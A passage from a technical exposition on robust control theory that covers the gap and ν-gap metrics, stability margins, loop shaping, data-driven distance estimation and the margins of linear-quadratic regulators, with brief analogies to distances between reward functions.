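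The textbook example shows both the theorem's use and its main difficulty. With C = 1, the loop around P₁ has a margin of 0.71. P₃ is at a gap of 0.02 from P₁, so the theorem guarantees that C stabilises it. P₂ is at a gap of at least 0.89, since the gap is never smaller than the ν-gap, and its loop is unstable. With C = 0.2, the margin around P₁ falls to 0.21, even though this lower-gain controller does stabilise P₂. The margin falls because a plant whose response to a constant input was −5 instead of 100 would destabilise the loop, and that plant is at a gap of only 0.21 from P₁. An engineer who has measured the response can rule such a plant out, but this does not change the margin.

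The result depends on the units. If the engineer measures the output in units five times as large, P₁ becomes 20/(s + 1) and the controller gain of 0.2 becomes 1, while the loop itself has not changed. The margins of the two controllers now change places:

| | Original units | Units five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of P₁ with the weaker controller | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Margin of P₁ with the stronger controller | 0.71 | 0.20 |
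| ν-gap between P₁ and P₂ | 0.89 | 0.52 |

Georgiou and Smith's theorem also holds for the ν-gap. In the new units, it guarantees that the weaker controller stabilises P₂, because 0.52 is less than 0.71, but it gives no guarantee for the stronger one. MathWorks therefore tells users to multiply the plant by weighting functions before they use either distance for design. The weights can vary with frequency, which lets the engineer choose where model errors count most. Choosing them requires some knowledge of the intended controller, and this same circularity led engineers to repeat identification and design. Once the weights are fixed, the guarantee covers every plant within the margin.

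Later work relaxes other assumptions. Renganathan treats the plant's parameters as random and bounds the probability that the gap exceeds a given threshold. *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (2026) considers nonlinear plants. It still uses the directed gap and a margin defined as the reciprocal of a projection's norm to find conditions under which a loop's signals stay bounded after the plant changes.

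### The price of a model error

A stable loop can still perform badly. What the engineer wants to know is how far the loop with the true plant will behave differently from the loop with the model. Date and Cantoni, in *Validation of Closed-Loop Behaviour From Noisy Frequency Response Measurements*, state a bound in both directions. If C stabilises both P₁ and P₂, then

gap(P₁, P₂) ≤ ‖H(P₁, C) − H(P₂, C)‖ ≤ ‖H(P₁, C)‖ · ‖H(P₂, C)‖ · gap(P₁, P₂).

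The proof of the lower bound starts with a pair of unit energy from the graph of P₁, fed into both loops as (d, r). The loop with P₁ returns the pair unchanged, because H picks out the part that belongs to the plant's graph and the whole pair is already in it. The loop with P₂ returns some pair from the graph of P₂, so the two results differ by at least the distance from the original pair to that graph. Choosing the pair farthest from that graph, and repeating the argument with the plants exchanged, gives the gap as the lower bound.

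For the upper bound, with one input and one output, direct subtraction gives

H(P₁, C) − H(P₂, C) = (P₁ − P₂)/((1 + P₁C)(1 + P₂C)) · [−C, −C²; 1, C].

The bottom right entry is the formula from the discussion of system identification, in which the controller determines how much an open-loop error matters. Taking norms at a single frequency shows that the closed-loop difference equals the sine of the angle between the lines of slopes P₁(iω) and P₂(iω), divided by the margin of each loop at that frequency. Over all frequencies, that sine is at most the gap and those margins are at least b₁ = b(P₁, C) and b₂ = b(P₂, C), so

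‖H(P₁, C) − H(P₂, C)‖ ≤ gap(P₁, P₂)/(b₁b₂).

The amplification factor is 1/(b₁b₂), so a model error can have a larger effect when the controller's margins are smaller. For P_u and P_s with C = 1, both margins are about 0.71 and the factor is 2. The bound is 0.004, which is also the actual difference. With C = 10, both margins fall to 0.10 and the factor rises to about 100. The bound is 0.2, but the actual difference is only 0.002. The bound is much larger because it assumes that the largest plant difference and the largest amplification occur at the same frequency, whereas these plants differ most at low frequencies and this controller amplifies most at high ones.

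Before the engineer tries the true plant, b₂ is unknown, but it is at least b₁ − gap. If the gap is smaller than b₁, substituting this value bounds the closed-loop difference by gap/(b₁(b₁ − gap)). With b₁ = 0.3, doubling the gap from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the bound, from about 1.7 to about 6.7.

These inequalities resemble the sound and complete bounds for reward distances, L · d ≤ W ≤ U · d. In control, the lower constant is 1 for every controller that stabilises both plants. No single upper constant works for all these controllers, because their margins can be arbitrarily small. For controllers that keep both margins above some level α, the upper constant is 1/α².

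Date and Cantoni use the lower bound to check a model against a plant that is already running under feedback. Estimating H directly from the measurements would describe the plant only with its current controller, so they estimate the angle between model and plant at each frequency instead. If the angle is large at some frequency, any controller that stabilises both will give noticeably different loops there, and the engineer may need a better model before designing a new controller.

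### The coarsest topology

A distance determines which sequences of plants converge to a given plant. This structure is called a topology, and a coarser topology lets more sequences converge. A reasonable requirement for feedback is that if plants P_n converge to P, then any controller C that stabilises P also stabilises P_n for all sufficiently large n, and the responses H(P_n, C) converge to H(P, C).

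As with rewards, setting the distance between any two different plants to 1 meets the requirement but is useless in practice. We therefore want to know how small the distances can be while still meeting the requirement.

If the closed-loop responses converge under even one stabilising controller, the lower half of the two-sided bound forces the gap to zero. Conversely, if the gap goes to zero, the Georgiou-Smith theorem and the upper bound give stability and convergence under every controller that stabilises P. Plants therefore converge to P in the gap exactly when their closed loops with these controllers become stable and the responses converge. Any other distance that guarantees this closed-loop behaviour must be at least as strict, meaning that plants that converge under it also converge in the gap.

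Comparing plants by subtraction is stricter than it needs to be. As ε shrinks, 1/(s − ε) and 1/(s + ε) both approach 1/s in the gap metric. The gap between them is about 2ε, but the largest difference between their frequency responses grows like 2/ε. For stable plants, however, subtraction gives the same topology as the gap. Open loop is the case C = 0, where the difference between the two H matrices has the norm ‖P₁ − P₂‖∞. If the lags in P₂ became ever shorter, P₂ would converge to P₁ under both measures. The open-loop comparison was misleading because the lags had a fixed length and the controller had a fixed gain. Convergence describes only what happens in the limit, so an engineer needs the stability margin to judge how close is close enough.

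Zames and El-Sakkary had already argued that every metric with this kind of robustness is equivalent to the gap, and Vidyasagar described the topology of the graph metric as the weakest in which feedback stability is robust. Since the graph metric lies between the gap and twice the gap, the two metrics give the same topology. These proofs relied on coprime factors, which some linear systems may lack. In *Linear feedback systems and the graph topology*, Cantoni and Vinnicombe (2002) proved the result for general linear systems using only the geometry of the sets of input-output pairs. Skalse and colleagues have a comparable uniqueness theorem for distances between rewards.

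The result depends on the requirement that performance converge. For plants that finite-dimensional models can approximate, an even coarser topology keeps stability robust, but arbitrarily small changes in the plant may then cause jumps in the closed-loop responses.

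## The ν-gap and its exact match with the stability margin

Computing the gap requires searching over all stable transfer functions Q, and the result does not show at which frequency the two plants differ. *Frequency domain uncertainty and the graph topology* (Vinnicombe, 1993) introduced the ν-gap, or Vinnicombe metric, which engineers can calculate from the two frequency responses and a count of unstable poles. The ν-gap is never larger than the gap, and it gives the same topology and the same stability guarantee.

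### Distance at a single frequency

At any one frequency, a plant multiplies its input by a complex number P(iω), so the formula for the gap between two lines applies:

ψ(ω) = |P₁(iω) − P₂(iω)| / ( √(1 + |P₁(iω)|²) · √(1 + |P₂(iω)|²) ).

Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Robust Control, H∞, ν and Glover-McFarlane*, interpret this as a distance on the Riemann sphere. A ball of diameter 1 sits on the complex plane, touching it at 0. A straight line from the top of the ball to the point P(iω) crosses the surface at one other point, which represents the plant's response. Then ψ(ω) is the straight-line distance, through the ball, between the points for the two plants. Responses near zero lie near the bottom, responses of size 1 lie on the equator, and very large ones lie close together near the top. This is why gains of 100 and −100 are close together, while 1 and −1 are on opposite sides of the ball,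 at the maximum distance of 1.

The stability margin is also a distance on the same ball. A loop is at the edge of stability when 1 + PC = 0 at some frequency, which means P = −1/C there. Rearranging the formula for the margin shows that, for a stable loop, b(P, C) is the smallest distance on the ball between P(iω) and −1/C(iω) over all frequencies.

The largest value of ψ over all frequencies is not a reliable distance between plants. For the zero plant and ε/(s − 1), it is at most ε, although the gap between them is 1. The controller C = 0 stabilises the zero plant with a margin of 1, the highest possible, but leaves ε/(s − 1) unstable. Young points out that, by this measure, every stable plant has unstable plants arbitrarily close to it.

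The failure occurs because a frequency response describes signals that have no beginning. If signals can extend into the infinite past, the equation for ε/(s − 1) has a finite-energy output even for a sudden push at time zero, namely −εe^t before the push and zero after it. A real machine cannot respond before the push, so its output grows like e^t afterwards. Both solutions have the same frequency response.

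### The winding-number condition

Vinnicombe's remedy was to keep ψ and add a test for such cases. Consider the curve

f(ω) = 1 + P₁(iω) · P₂(iω)*,

where the star denotes the complex conjugate, and follow it as ω rises from −∞ to ∞. The winding number of the curve is the number of anticlockwise turns it makes around the origin. For plants without poles on the imaginary axis, the ν-gap is

δ(P₁, P₂) = the largest value of ψ(ω), if f never passes through the origin and its winding number equals the number of unstable poles of P₁ minus that of P₂;

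δ(P₁, P₂) = 1 otherwise.

With P₁ = ε/(s − 1) and P₂ = 0, the curve stays at 1 and so makes no turns, but P₁ has one more unstable pole than P₂. The condition therefore fails, and the ν-gap is 1.

The textbook plants 100/(s − 1) and 100/(s + 1) also differ by one unstable pole. For them,

f(ω) = 1 − 10,000/(iω − 1)².

This curve starts near 1, passes through −9,999 at ω = 0 and returns to 1, making one anticlockwise turn. The turn matches the extra unstable pole, so the condition holds and the ν-gap is the largest value of ψ.

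Changing one plant gradually into the other helps show why we count turns. The curve f passes through the origin exactly when the two responses lie on opposite sides of the ball, where ψ = 1. Moving the pole from −1 to 1 turns ε/(s + 1) into ε/(s − 1). Halfway there, the plant is ε/s. Its response at ω = 0 is infinite, so it lies at the top of the ball, at distance 1 from the zero plant. Moving the pole of 100/(s + 1) in the same way gives 100/s at the halfway point. Its infinite response is only 0.01 from the original plant's response of 100, since both are near the top. *Homotopy for the ν-gap* proves that the winding-number condition holds exactly when a suitable continuous path connects the plants.

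### The guarantee and its converse

On a ball of diameter 1, two points at straight-line distance d are arcsin d apart along the surface. The shortest route along the surface from P₁(iω) to −1/C(iω) is never longer than a detour through P₂(iω). Applying this at every frequency gives

arcsin b(P₂, C) ≥ arcsin b(P₁, C) − arcsin δ(P₁, P₂).

Geometry alone gives this inequality for the smallest distance between P₂ and −1/C, even if the second loop is unstable. The winding-number condition ensures that the second loop is stable whenever δ(P₁, P₂) is less than b(P₁, C). If the controller changes too, the engineer also subtracts the arcsine of the distance δ between the two controllers.

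The arcsin inequality guarantees a slightly larger margin than subtracting the ν-gap from the original margin. For a margin of 0.5 and a ν-gap of 0.3, it guarantees 0.22, while subtraction gives 0.2. Young reports that the bound is sharp, so no stronger bound can hold for all plants at a given ν-gap.

The margin b also guarantees minimum values for the two older safety measures that engineers use for single loops. Bernhardsson and Åström give a gain margin of at least (1 + b)/(1 − b) and a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin b. A loop with b = 0.3 can therefore tolerate a gain increase of up to a factor of 1.86, or an extra phase lag of up to 35°.

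So far, the ν-gap offers what the gap offers, but with an easier calculation. It also has a converse that the gap lacks. Let β be smaller than the best margin that any controller can achieve with P₁. Then

every controller C with b(P₁, C) > β stabilises P₂ if and only if δ(P₁, P₂) ≤ β.

If P₂ is farther than β from P₁, some controller has a margin above β with P₁ but fails with P₂. For example, the constant gains P₁ = 1 and P₂ = 2 are 0.32 apart. The controller C = −1/2 has a margin equal to this distance with P₁, but it fails with P₂ because 1 + P₂C = 0.

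The Georgiou-Smith theorem concerns the plants that a given controller stabilises, and the converse concerns the controllers that stabilise both of two given plants. Together they show why no smaller distance can give the same guarantee. Suppose that another distance d also guarantees stability whenever it is less than the margin, and that d(P₁, P₂) = β, where β is below the best achievable margin for P₁. Every controller whose margin with P₁ exceeds β then stabilises P₂, so by the converse the ν-gap is at most β. For larger β, no controller has a sufficient margin, so the guarantee applies to none. Vinnicombe therefore describes the ν-gap as the smallest metric for which the robust stabilisation result holds.

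In many examples, the ν-gap is almost the same as the gap. For 1/s and 1/(s + 0.1), Bernhardsson and Åström report a gap of 0.09951 and a ν-gap of 0.09950, and the two metrics differ by at most 0.0001 for the pairs in MathWorks' documentation. For such pairs, the main practical benefit of the ν-gap is that ψ shows the frequencies at which the plants differ.

### The three plants again

For P₁ = 100/(s + 1) and P₃ = 100/(s − 1), the formula reduces to

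ψ(ω) = 200/(10,001 + ω²),

which is largest at ω = 0. The ν-gap is 200/10,001, or about 0.02. With C = 1, the margin of P₁ is 0.707, so the guaranteed margin of P₃ is sin(45° − 1.15°) = 0.693. Its actual margin is 0.700. The loss is only half of what the bound allows, because the loop around P₁ is weakest at high frequencies while the two plants differ most at zero frequency.

The ν-gap between P₁ and P₂, the plant with two short lags, is 0.888. At about 5.5 radians per second, where the open-loop difference between these plants is largest, both responses are so large that ψ is only 0.015. ψ peaks at about 66 radians per second, where the responses have sizes of 1.5 and 0.4 and differ by 118° in phase, so they lie far apart on the ball. P₂ is farther from P₁ than the margin of 0.707, so the guarantee does not cover it. The controller C = 1 destabilises P₂, which is an instance of the converse.

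In these units, no controller's guarantee can cover P₂, because the best possible margin with P₁ is 0.711 by Georgiou and Smith's formula, and the ν-gap between P₁ and P₂ is 0.888. A change of output units brought the controller with a gain of 0.2 within the guarantee, and engineers can do this more systematically by multiplying each plant by a weight W. If the controller for the weighted plant has a gain of 1, the real controller has a gain of W. The margin of P₁ is then 0.71 in every row of the table, so the guarantee covers any plant whose ν-gap from P₁ is below 0.71.

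| Weight W | Weighted P₁ | ν-gap to P₂ | ν-gap to P₃ | Plants covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100/(s + 1) | 0.89 | 0.02 | P₃ |
| 0.2 | 20/(s + 1) | 0.52 | 0.10 | P₂ and P₃ |
| 0.01 | 1/(s + 1) | 0.05 | 1 | P₂ |

The guarantee is consistent with the actual closed loops in all three rows, including the last, where a gain of 0.01 is just too weak to stabilise P₃. For P₂ with a gain of 0.2, the guaranteed margin is 0.23 and the actual margin is 0.34.

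The weight determines which frequencies matter. Without a weight, the response of P₁ falls to size 1 at about 100 radians per second. With a weight of 0.2 it does so at about 20, and with a weight of 0.01 it has size 1 only at zero frequency. Using no weight therefore means asking for a loop that reacts within about a hundredth of a second, which the lags in P₂ do not allow.

### Loop shaping

The weights in the table are constants, but engineers usually let them vary with frequency. Bernhardsson and Åström describe the standard procedure, due to Glover and McFarlane. The engineer chooses weights W₁ and W₂ that give the shaped plant W₂PW₁ a high gain at low frequencies, where the loop should follow commands and resist disturbances, and a low gain at high frequencies, where sensor noise and dynamics missing from the model dominate. The engineer then calculates the best margin that any controller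 can achieve with the shaped plant. If it is below 0.25, the desired performance leaves too little robustness, and the engineer revises the weights. Otherwise, the engineer designs a controller K with a margin close to the best and installs W₁KW₂.

The engineer chooses the weights for their gains alone and leaves phase and stability to the last step. This works because a controller K with a good margin cannot change the chosen shape much. With one input, one output and a margin of 0.3, K reduces the gain by at most a factor of about 3.2 where the shaped plant's gain is very high, and raises it by at most about the same factor where that gain is very low. *Distance Measures for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Lanzon and Papageorgiou, 2009) reports that designers have used the work of Georgiou and Smith and of Vinnicombe for several experimental controllers, including two that flew successfully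 on a Harrier aircraft.

A low margin can also reveal that a loop is fragile when its nominal response looks good. Bernhardsson and Åström take a model of a distillation column with two inputs and two outputs and a controller that inverts the model. In the nominal loop, each output follows its own command smoothly, with a time constant of 1, and does not respond to the other command. If one valve then delivers 20% more than it should and the other 20% less, the outputs overshoot by about 500%. This happens because the plant responds about 142 times as strongly to some combinations of inputs as to others, and the controller cancels this difference using a model that is no longer exact. For the nominal loop, the formula for b gives a margin below 0.09 for any choice of one unit shared by the inputs and one shared by the outputs, so the engineer can detect the fragility before any valve error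 occurs.

### Where the guarantee is loose

A large ν-gap means that some controller with a good margin on the first plant will fail on the second. The engineer has one particular controller, which may work perfectly well. Take two plants that resonate at slightly different frequencies,

0.05/(s² + 0.02s + 1) and 0.05/(s² + 0.02s + 1.1).

Both plants are stable, and their resonances are 5% apart. At frequencies between the two resonances, the first plant's phase has already shifted and the second's has not, so the ν-gap between them is 0.92. The controller C = 0 has a margin of only 0.37 with the first plant, so the guarantee does not cover the second, even though the second plant is stable without feedback.

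Lanzon and Papageorgiou attribute part of this looseness to the type of error that the ν-gap assumes. It allows for errors in the plant's normalised factors, which include missing fast dynamics and low-frequency errors. If the real error is of only one type, the family of plants that the ν-gap allows around the model is larger than necessary. They define a general distance, which includes the ν-gap as a special case, and a stability margin to match. Engineers can adapt both to other types of error, such as an error proportional to the plant's response. In their example with a lightly damped plant, which keeps ringing after a disturbance, another version does better than the ν-gap. Some of these distances are not metrics because they depend on which plant is nominal, but Lanzon and Papageorgiou see little harm in that, since engineers normally measure from a nominal plant. They suggest computing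 several distances for a set of models and using the type of error that gives the smallest family containing them all.

### Time-varying and nonlinear plants

The theory so far covers linear plants whose laws do not change over time. *Robust stability properties of the ν-gap metric for time-varying systems*, by Khong, Cantoni and Jönsson, extends it to linear plants whose laws do change. These plants have no ordinary frequency response, so the paper replaces the winding number with an index that compares the number of independent signals an operator sends to zero with the number it cannot produce. The arcsin inequality and the upper and lower bounds on the change in the closed-loop response still hold. The paper proves the converse only for a class of systems whose laws repeat periodically, which includes many loops with a digital controller.

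The ν-gap is harder to extend to nonlinear plants. Brinsmead (2002) notes that the winding-number condition is inherently linear because it is defined in the frequency domain. *Homotopy for the ν-gap* suggests using a continuous path between two plants to extend the metric, since such a path does not depend on linearity.

Nonlinear versions of the gap exist, but their link to the stability margin is weaker. In *A biased approach to nonlinear robust stability and performance*, French and Bian explain that for nonlinear systems, the reciprocal of the loop's largest amplification is only a lower bound on how much plant error the loop can survive. They give an example of a robust loop for which this bound is zero. The plant obeys dy/dt = θy + u, where θ is positive and unknown, and the controller applies u = −ky, where the gain k starts at zero and grows at the rate αy².

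Any disturbance that moves the output, however small, makes the output grow until k reaches θ. Since k is α times the accumulated energy of the measured output, that energy must reach at least θ/α. The ratio of output to disturbance therefore grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks, and its reciprocal goes to zero. Yet the output stays bounded for every finite-energy disturbance, and the loop tolerates small changes in the plant. French and Bian recover a useful guarantee by allowing a fixed amount of output plus an amount proportional to the disturbance. They also show that the controller with the best nominal performance need not be the most robust, whereas for linear plants the same margin measures both.

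### Estimating the distance from measurements

All the calculations above need both transfer functions, but the true plant is usually unknown. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026) estimate the ν-gap from experiments without fitting a model of the true plant. They apply the same random input to the plant and its model, split the signals into frequencies and calculate ψ at each. They then give the next input more energy at the frequencies where ψ was large. After many rounds, almost all of the input's energy is near the frequency where the two systems differ most, and the input's strength before rescaling gives the estimate. The winding number requires data at all frequencies, so they calculate it from the first ten rounds, before the input covers too few frequencies.

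The method was tested in simulation on power-station gas turbines, with the fuel valve's position as input and electrical power as output. For a turbine and a model built from data on a similar one, the estimated ν-gap, averaged over 100 runs, settled at the correct value of 0.217 after about 60 rounds. For two General Electric turbines of about 294 and 88 megawatts, it settled at 0.332 after about 100 rounds.

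Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a controller tuned for the larger turbine may also suit the smaller one. The guarantee requires a stability margin above 0.332, but they did not estimate the margin. A margin of 0.3, which is good by MathWorks' standard, would be too small. Each round takes seven and a half minutes of operation, so 60 rounds would occupy a real turbine for seven and a half hours.

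A third test compares a stable system with a copy that has 1.8 times the gain and a one-step delay. The largest value of ψ is 0.93, but the delay makes the curve f wind around the origin. The procedure detects this after ten rounds and sets the ν-gap to 1.

*Behavioral uncertainty quantification for data-driven control* (Padoan, Coulson and colleagues, 2022) estimates a version of the gap from a single recording of each system. The method cuts each recording into overlapping windows of L time steps, which become the columns of a matrix. If the input was varied enough and there is no noise, the columns span every input-output sequence of length L that the linear system can produce. The distance between two systems is then the sine of the largest angle between their spans, which standard matrix software can calculate. This distance is also the largest relative error from replacing a sequence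 from one system with the nearest sequence from the other.

### Random plants

The guarantee treats every plant within the margin as equally worth protecting against, including plants that hardly ever occur. *Stereographic Projection of Probabilistic Frequency-Domain Uncertainty* (2024) began a line of work that replaces this set of plants with a probability distribution, using the ν-gap and the Riemann sphere. Renganathan continued it in 2025 with the ordinary gap. If the plant's parameters follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and m is the expected gap from the nominal plant, then a controller with nominal margin b > m stabilises the random plant with probability at least

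1 − exp( −(b − m)² / (2σ²L²) ).

Here L is an upper limit on how fast the gap changes with the parameters. With b = 0.3, m = 0.1 and σL = 0.05, the probability is at least 99.97%. Doubling σL lowers the guarantee to 86%. The engineer needs to know L. Renganathan also assumes that every possible plant is stable, which excludes pairs with different numbers of unstable poles, where the gap and the ν-gap are most useful.

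*Distance Between Stochastic Linear Systems* (Renganathan and Khong, 2025) compares two random systems using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. One version measures how far the probability moves on the Riemann sphere at each frequency, then takes the largest value across frequencies. The other measures how far it moves using the gap between whole plants. The first version never exceeds the second, just as the ν-gap never exceeds the gap.

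Renganathan and Khong leave a performance guarantee for these distances to future work. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is an average, so it can be small even when a few plants are far from the nominal one. If 99% of the plants equal the nominal one and the other 1% are at a distance of 0.9, the average is 0.009. A controller with a margin of 0.3 could still fail on that 1%.

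## Quadratic costs: a wrong objective compared with a wrong plant

All of these distances compare plants. Control engineers also have objectives, and in one classical setting, the linear-quadratic regulator, they can calculate exactly how much a wrong objective worsens performance. The regulator is the controller that minimises a quadratic cost for a linear plant. This cost is a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort over time. The engineer chooses the weights to express what matters, so the cost is a reward function with its sign reversed.

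### A wrong weight

Take the plant x′ = x + u, where x is the deviation from the desired value, x′ is its rate of change per second and u is the control input. Its transfer function is 1/(s − 1), so any deviation grows like e^t if nobody controls it. The engineer can measure x and wants to minimise

J = ∫ (q·x² + r·u²) dt, from time zero to infinity, with q and r positive.

The controller u = −kx turns the plant into x′ = −(k − 1)x. For any gain k above 1, a deviation that starts at x₀ shrinks like e^(−(k−1)t), and the integral is

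J(k) = (q + r·k²)·x₀² / (2(k − 1)).

A gain near 1 lets the deviation linger, while a very high gain wastes effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives k² − 2k = q/r, so the best gain is

k* = 1 + √(1 + q/r).

Only the ratio q/r matters, because doubling both weights doubles the cost of every controller.

Suppose the true weights are q = r = 1, so that the best gain is 2.414. An engineer who designs for a different ratio of q to r will install a different gain, and the formula for J gives that gain's cost under the true weights. The last column of the table gives the longest delay between measurement and action that each loop can have without becoming unstable.

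| Ratio q/r used in the design | Gain | Extra true cost | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.00 | 3.6% | 0.60 s |
| 1 (correct) | 2.41 | 0 | 0.52 s |
| 4 | 3.24 | 6% | 0.41 s |
| 100 | 11.05 | 154% | 0.13 s |

Moderate errors add little to the cost because the increase, r(k − k*)²x₀²/(2(k − 1)), depends on the square of the error in the gain. Giving the deviation too little weight raises the cost by at most 3.6%, since the gain stays above 2. Giving it too much weight can raise the cost without limit, and a design for a ratio of 10,000 has about 21 times the cost of the best one.

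Every controller in the table still stabilises the plant. With a gain above 2, the deviation shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), whatever positive weights the engineer chose. The cost is an integral over infinite time, so a growing deviation would make it infinite even if q were tiny.

This protection depends on the form of the cost. If q is exactly 0, the optimal controller does nothing, and the deviation grows without limit. Discounting can have the same effect. With a discount factor of e^(−3t) at time t, the correct weights q = r = 1 give an optimal gain of 0.62, which is too low to stabilise the plant.

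### A wrong plant

Now let the engineer have the right objective and the wrong plant. The true plant is x′ = ax + u, but the engineer believes that a = 1 and installs the gain 2.414. The closed loop is

x′ = (a − 2.414)x,

which is unstable once a exceeds 2.414. The cost rises steeply before that point. Compared with the best controller for the true plant, the installed one costs 13% more at a = 1.5, 95% more at a = 2 and 48 times as much at a = 2.4.

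The closed-loop equation contains a and k but neither q nor r. An error in the objective therefore affects the loop's behaviour only through the engineer's choice of controller, while an error in the plant model still matters after the controller is chosen. If the controller stays the same, changing the objective changes only the score. The Georgiou-Smith theorem gives a condition under which a fixed controller still stabilises a changed plant. It has no counterpart for objectives, because changing the objective can't destabilise a loop whose controller is fixed. Errors in the objective can instead be measured by regret, which is how much worse a controller chosen for one objective scores under another than the best controller for that second objective.

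An objective error that only worsens performance on the model can make the real loop unstable when the plant model is also wrong. If the actuator responds 0.2 seconds late, the correctly designed loop stays stable, but the loop designed for a ratio of 100 becomes unstable. The difference already appears in the stability margin b(P,C) computed without the delay, which is 0.38 for the first loop, the best any controller can achieve with this plant, and 0.09 for the second.

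### Which controllers are optimal for some cost

An observer who sees only a controller may want to infer its objective. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding all the costs for which a given control law is optimal.

For the plant x′ = x + u, the formula for the best gain gives q/r = k(k − 2). The ratio is negative for gains between 1 and 2, so these gains stabilise the plant but are not optimal for any cost of the form above. Kalman found the general condition for plants with one input, constant linear feedback and a fully measured state. Let L be the loop gain, the transfer function once round the loop. A stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if |1 + L(iω)| is at least 1 at every frequency. In the example, L = k/(s − 1) and

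|1 + L(iω)|² = (ω² + (k − 1)²)/(ω² + 1),

which is at least 1 exactly when k is at least 2. Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the output by 1/|1 + L|, so an optimal regulator of this kind does not amplify disturbances at any frequency.

The condition applies only to costs without a product of x and u. With such a term, the cost ∫(1.25x² + 2xu + u²) dt makes the gain 1.5 optimal, and the expression in brackets is still positive whenever x or u is nonzero. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves for discrete-time linear plants that every stabilising linear feedback is optimal for some positive cost of this wider kind. Optimality for some cost then guarantees nothing beyond stability. In the example, even a gain of 1.01 is optimal for some such cost, though a 1% drop in gain would make the loop unstable.

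The other half of the inverse problem is how many costs share one controller. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, note that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes the controller. With more than one state, there are further possibilities. Let x₁ be the position of a cart and x₂ its velocity, with x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u, and let the cost be

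∫ (x₁² + 2c·x₁x₂ + x₂² + u²) dt.

The optimal controller is u = −x₁ − √3·x₂ for every c between −1 and 1. Adding the term 2c·x₁x₂ is potential shaping in continuous time. The term is the rate of change of c·x₁², so over the whole run it adds −c·x₁(0)² to the cost under every stabilising controller.

Such ambiguity is common because a cost often has more unknown weights than the controller has gains. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies controllers that plan a few steps ahead, take the first step and plan again. If such a controller is linear, with n states and m inputs, its actions cannot determine more than mn unknown weights. The cart has two gains, but its cost has three free weights even after the scale is fixed.

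The ambiguity does little harm on the original plant. With one input, completing the square turns any of these costs into

J = r ∫ (u + Kx)² dt + a constant that depends only on the starting state,

where u = −Kx is the optimal controller. Two costs with the same K therefore rank all stabilising controllers in the same order. Reward functions in general lack this property. In the earlier two-state example, a proxy reward of 1.12 for staying in B has the right optimal policy but still misorders other policies.

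Two costs that give the same optimal gain on one plant can give different gains on another. The costs ∫(1.25x² + 2xu + u²) dt and ∫(1.75x² + 2.5xu + u²) dt both make the gain 1.5 optimal for x′ = x + u. For x′ = 2x + u, the first gives a gain of 3.12 and the second 2.87. An observer who infers a cost from behaviour on one plant may therefore predict the wrong behaviour on another. For a fixed plant, Jin and colleagues prove that all costs consistent with the observed actions give the same optimal action at every state on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the observed states, and they bound how much the optimal actions can differ elsewhere.

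If the observer does not know the plant either, it cannot separate the plant from the controller when the gain is constant, as in Recht's example, where the data determine only the sum a + bk. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) uses the fact that a regulator with a deadline changes its gain as the deadline approaches. This variation can allow the observer to separate the plant from the controller and then look for the cost.

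### The regulator's guaranteed margins

For a plant with several states, x′ = Ax + Bu, the weights q and r become matrices Q and R. Kashyap and Lessard (2023), in *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators*, give the standard solution. The optimal controller is u = −R⁻¹BᵀX·x, where X is the stabilising solution of the algebraic Riccati equation

AᵀX + XA + Q − XBR⁻¹BᵀX = 0.

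For the one-state plant, this reduces to the quadratic equation for k*, with X = r·k*.

Kalman's condition also guarantees the regulator some tolerance for errors in the plant, because it keeps the curve L(iω) outside a disc of radius 1 centred on −1 in the complex plane. If the plant's true gain is m times the assumed one, the loop reaches the edge of stability only when the curve passes through −1/m. That point lies inside the disc for every m above 1/2, so the loop stays stable if the gain increases by any amount or falls to anything above half its assumed value. The condition also guarantees a phase margin. Where |L| = 1, a point outside the disc is at least 60° away from −1, so the loop tolerates up to 60° of extra phase lag. The gain k = 2 in the example is exactly at both limits.

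Engineers still value this guarantee. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares a linear-quadratic controller with a rival design for suppressing wing rock, an unwanted rolling oscillation in aircraft. The two have equally large margins on the plant tested, but only the linear-quadratic design guarantees them at every flight condition a production design must cover.

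The guarantee covers changes in gain or phase at the plant's input, but it gives little indication of how many seconds of delay the loop can tolerate. The controller for a ratio of 100 has an unlimited upper gain margin and a phase margin of 85°, but it reacts so quickly that a delay of 0.13 seconds uses up the phase margin. Kashyap and Lessard note that the guarantees are generally weaker in discrete time and for costs with products of x and u. They also note that, with several inputs, an arbitrarily small error in one input channel can destabilise some loops if the R term contains products of different inputs.

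### Adding a state estimator

The regulator uses every state variable, but most machines have sensors for only some of them, and sensors are noisy. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator therefore adds a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and uses the measurements to correct the model's state. The controller applies the regulator's gains to this estimate of the plant's state. If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, no other controller has a lower expected cost.

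Engineers wanted to know what margins this combination guarantees. The whole abstract of the answer, by Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, is "There are none." The proof is one example:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w, x₂′ = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The controller receives only y. The disturbance w has intensity σ, the sensor noise v has intensity 1, and the running cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Both regulator gains then equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and both filter gains equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

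Now let the true plant multiply the input by m, while the filter still assumes that m = 1. The closed loop has four states, two in the plant and two in the filter, so its poles are the roots of a polynomial of degree four. Stability requires all its coefficients to be positive, including the last two:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df.

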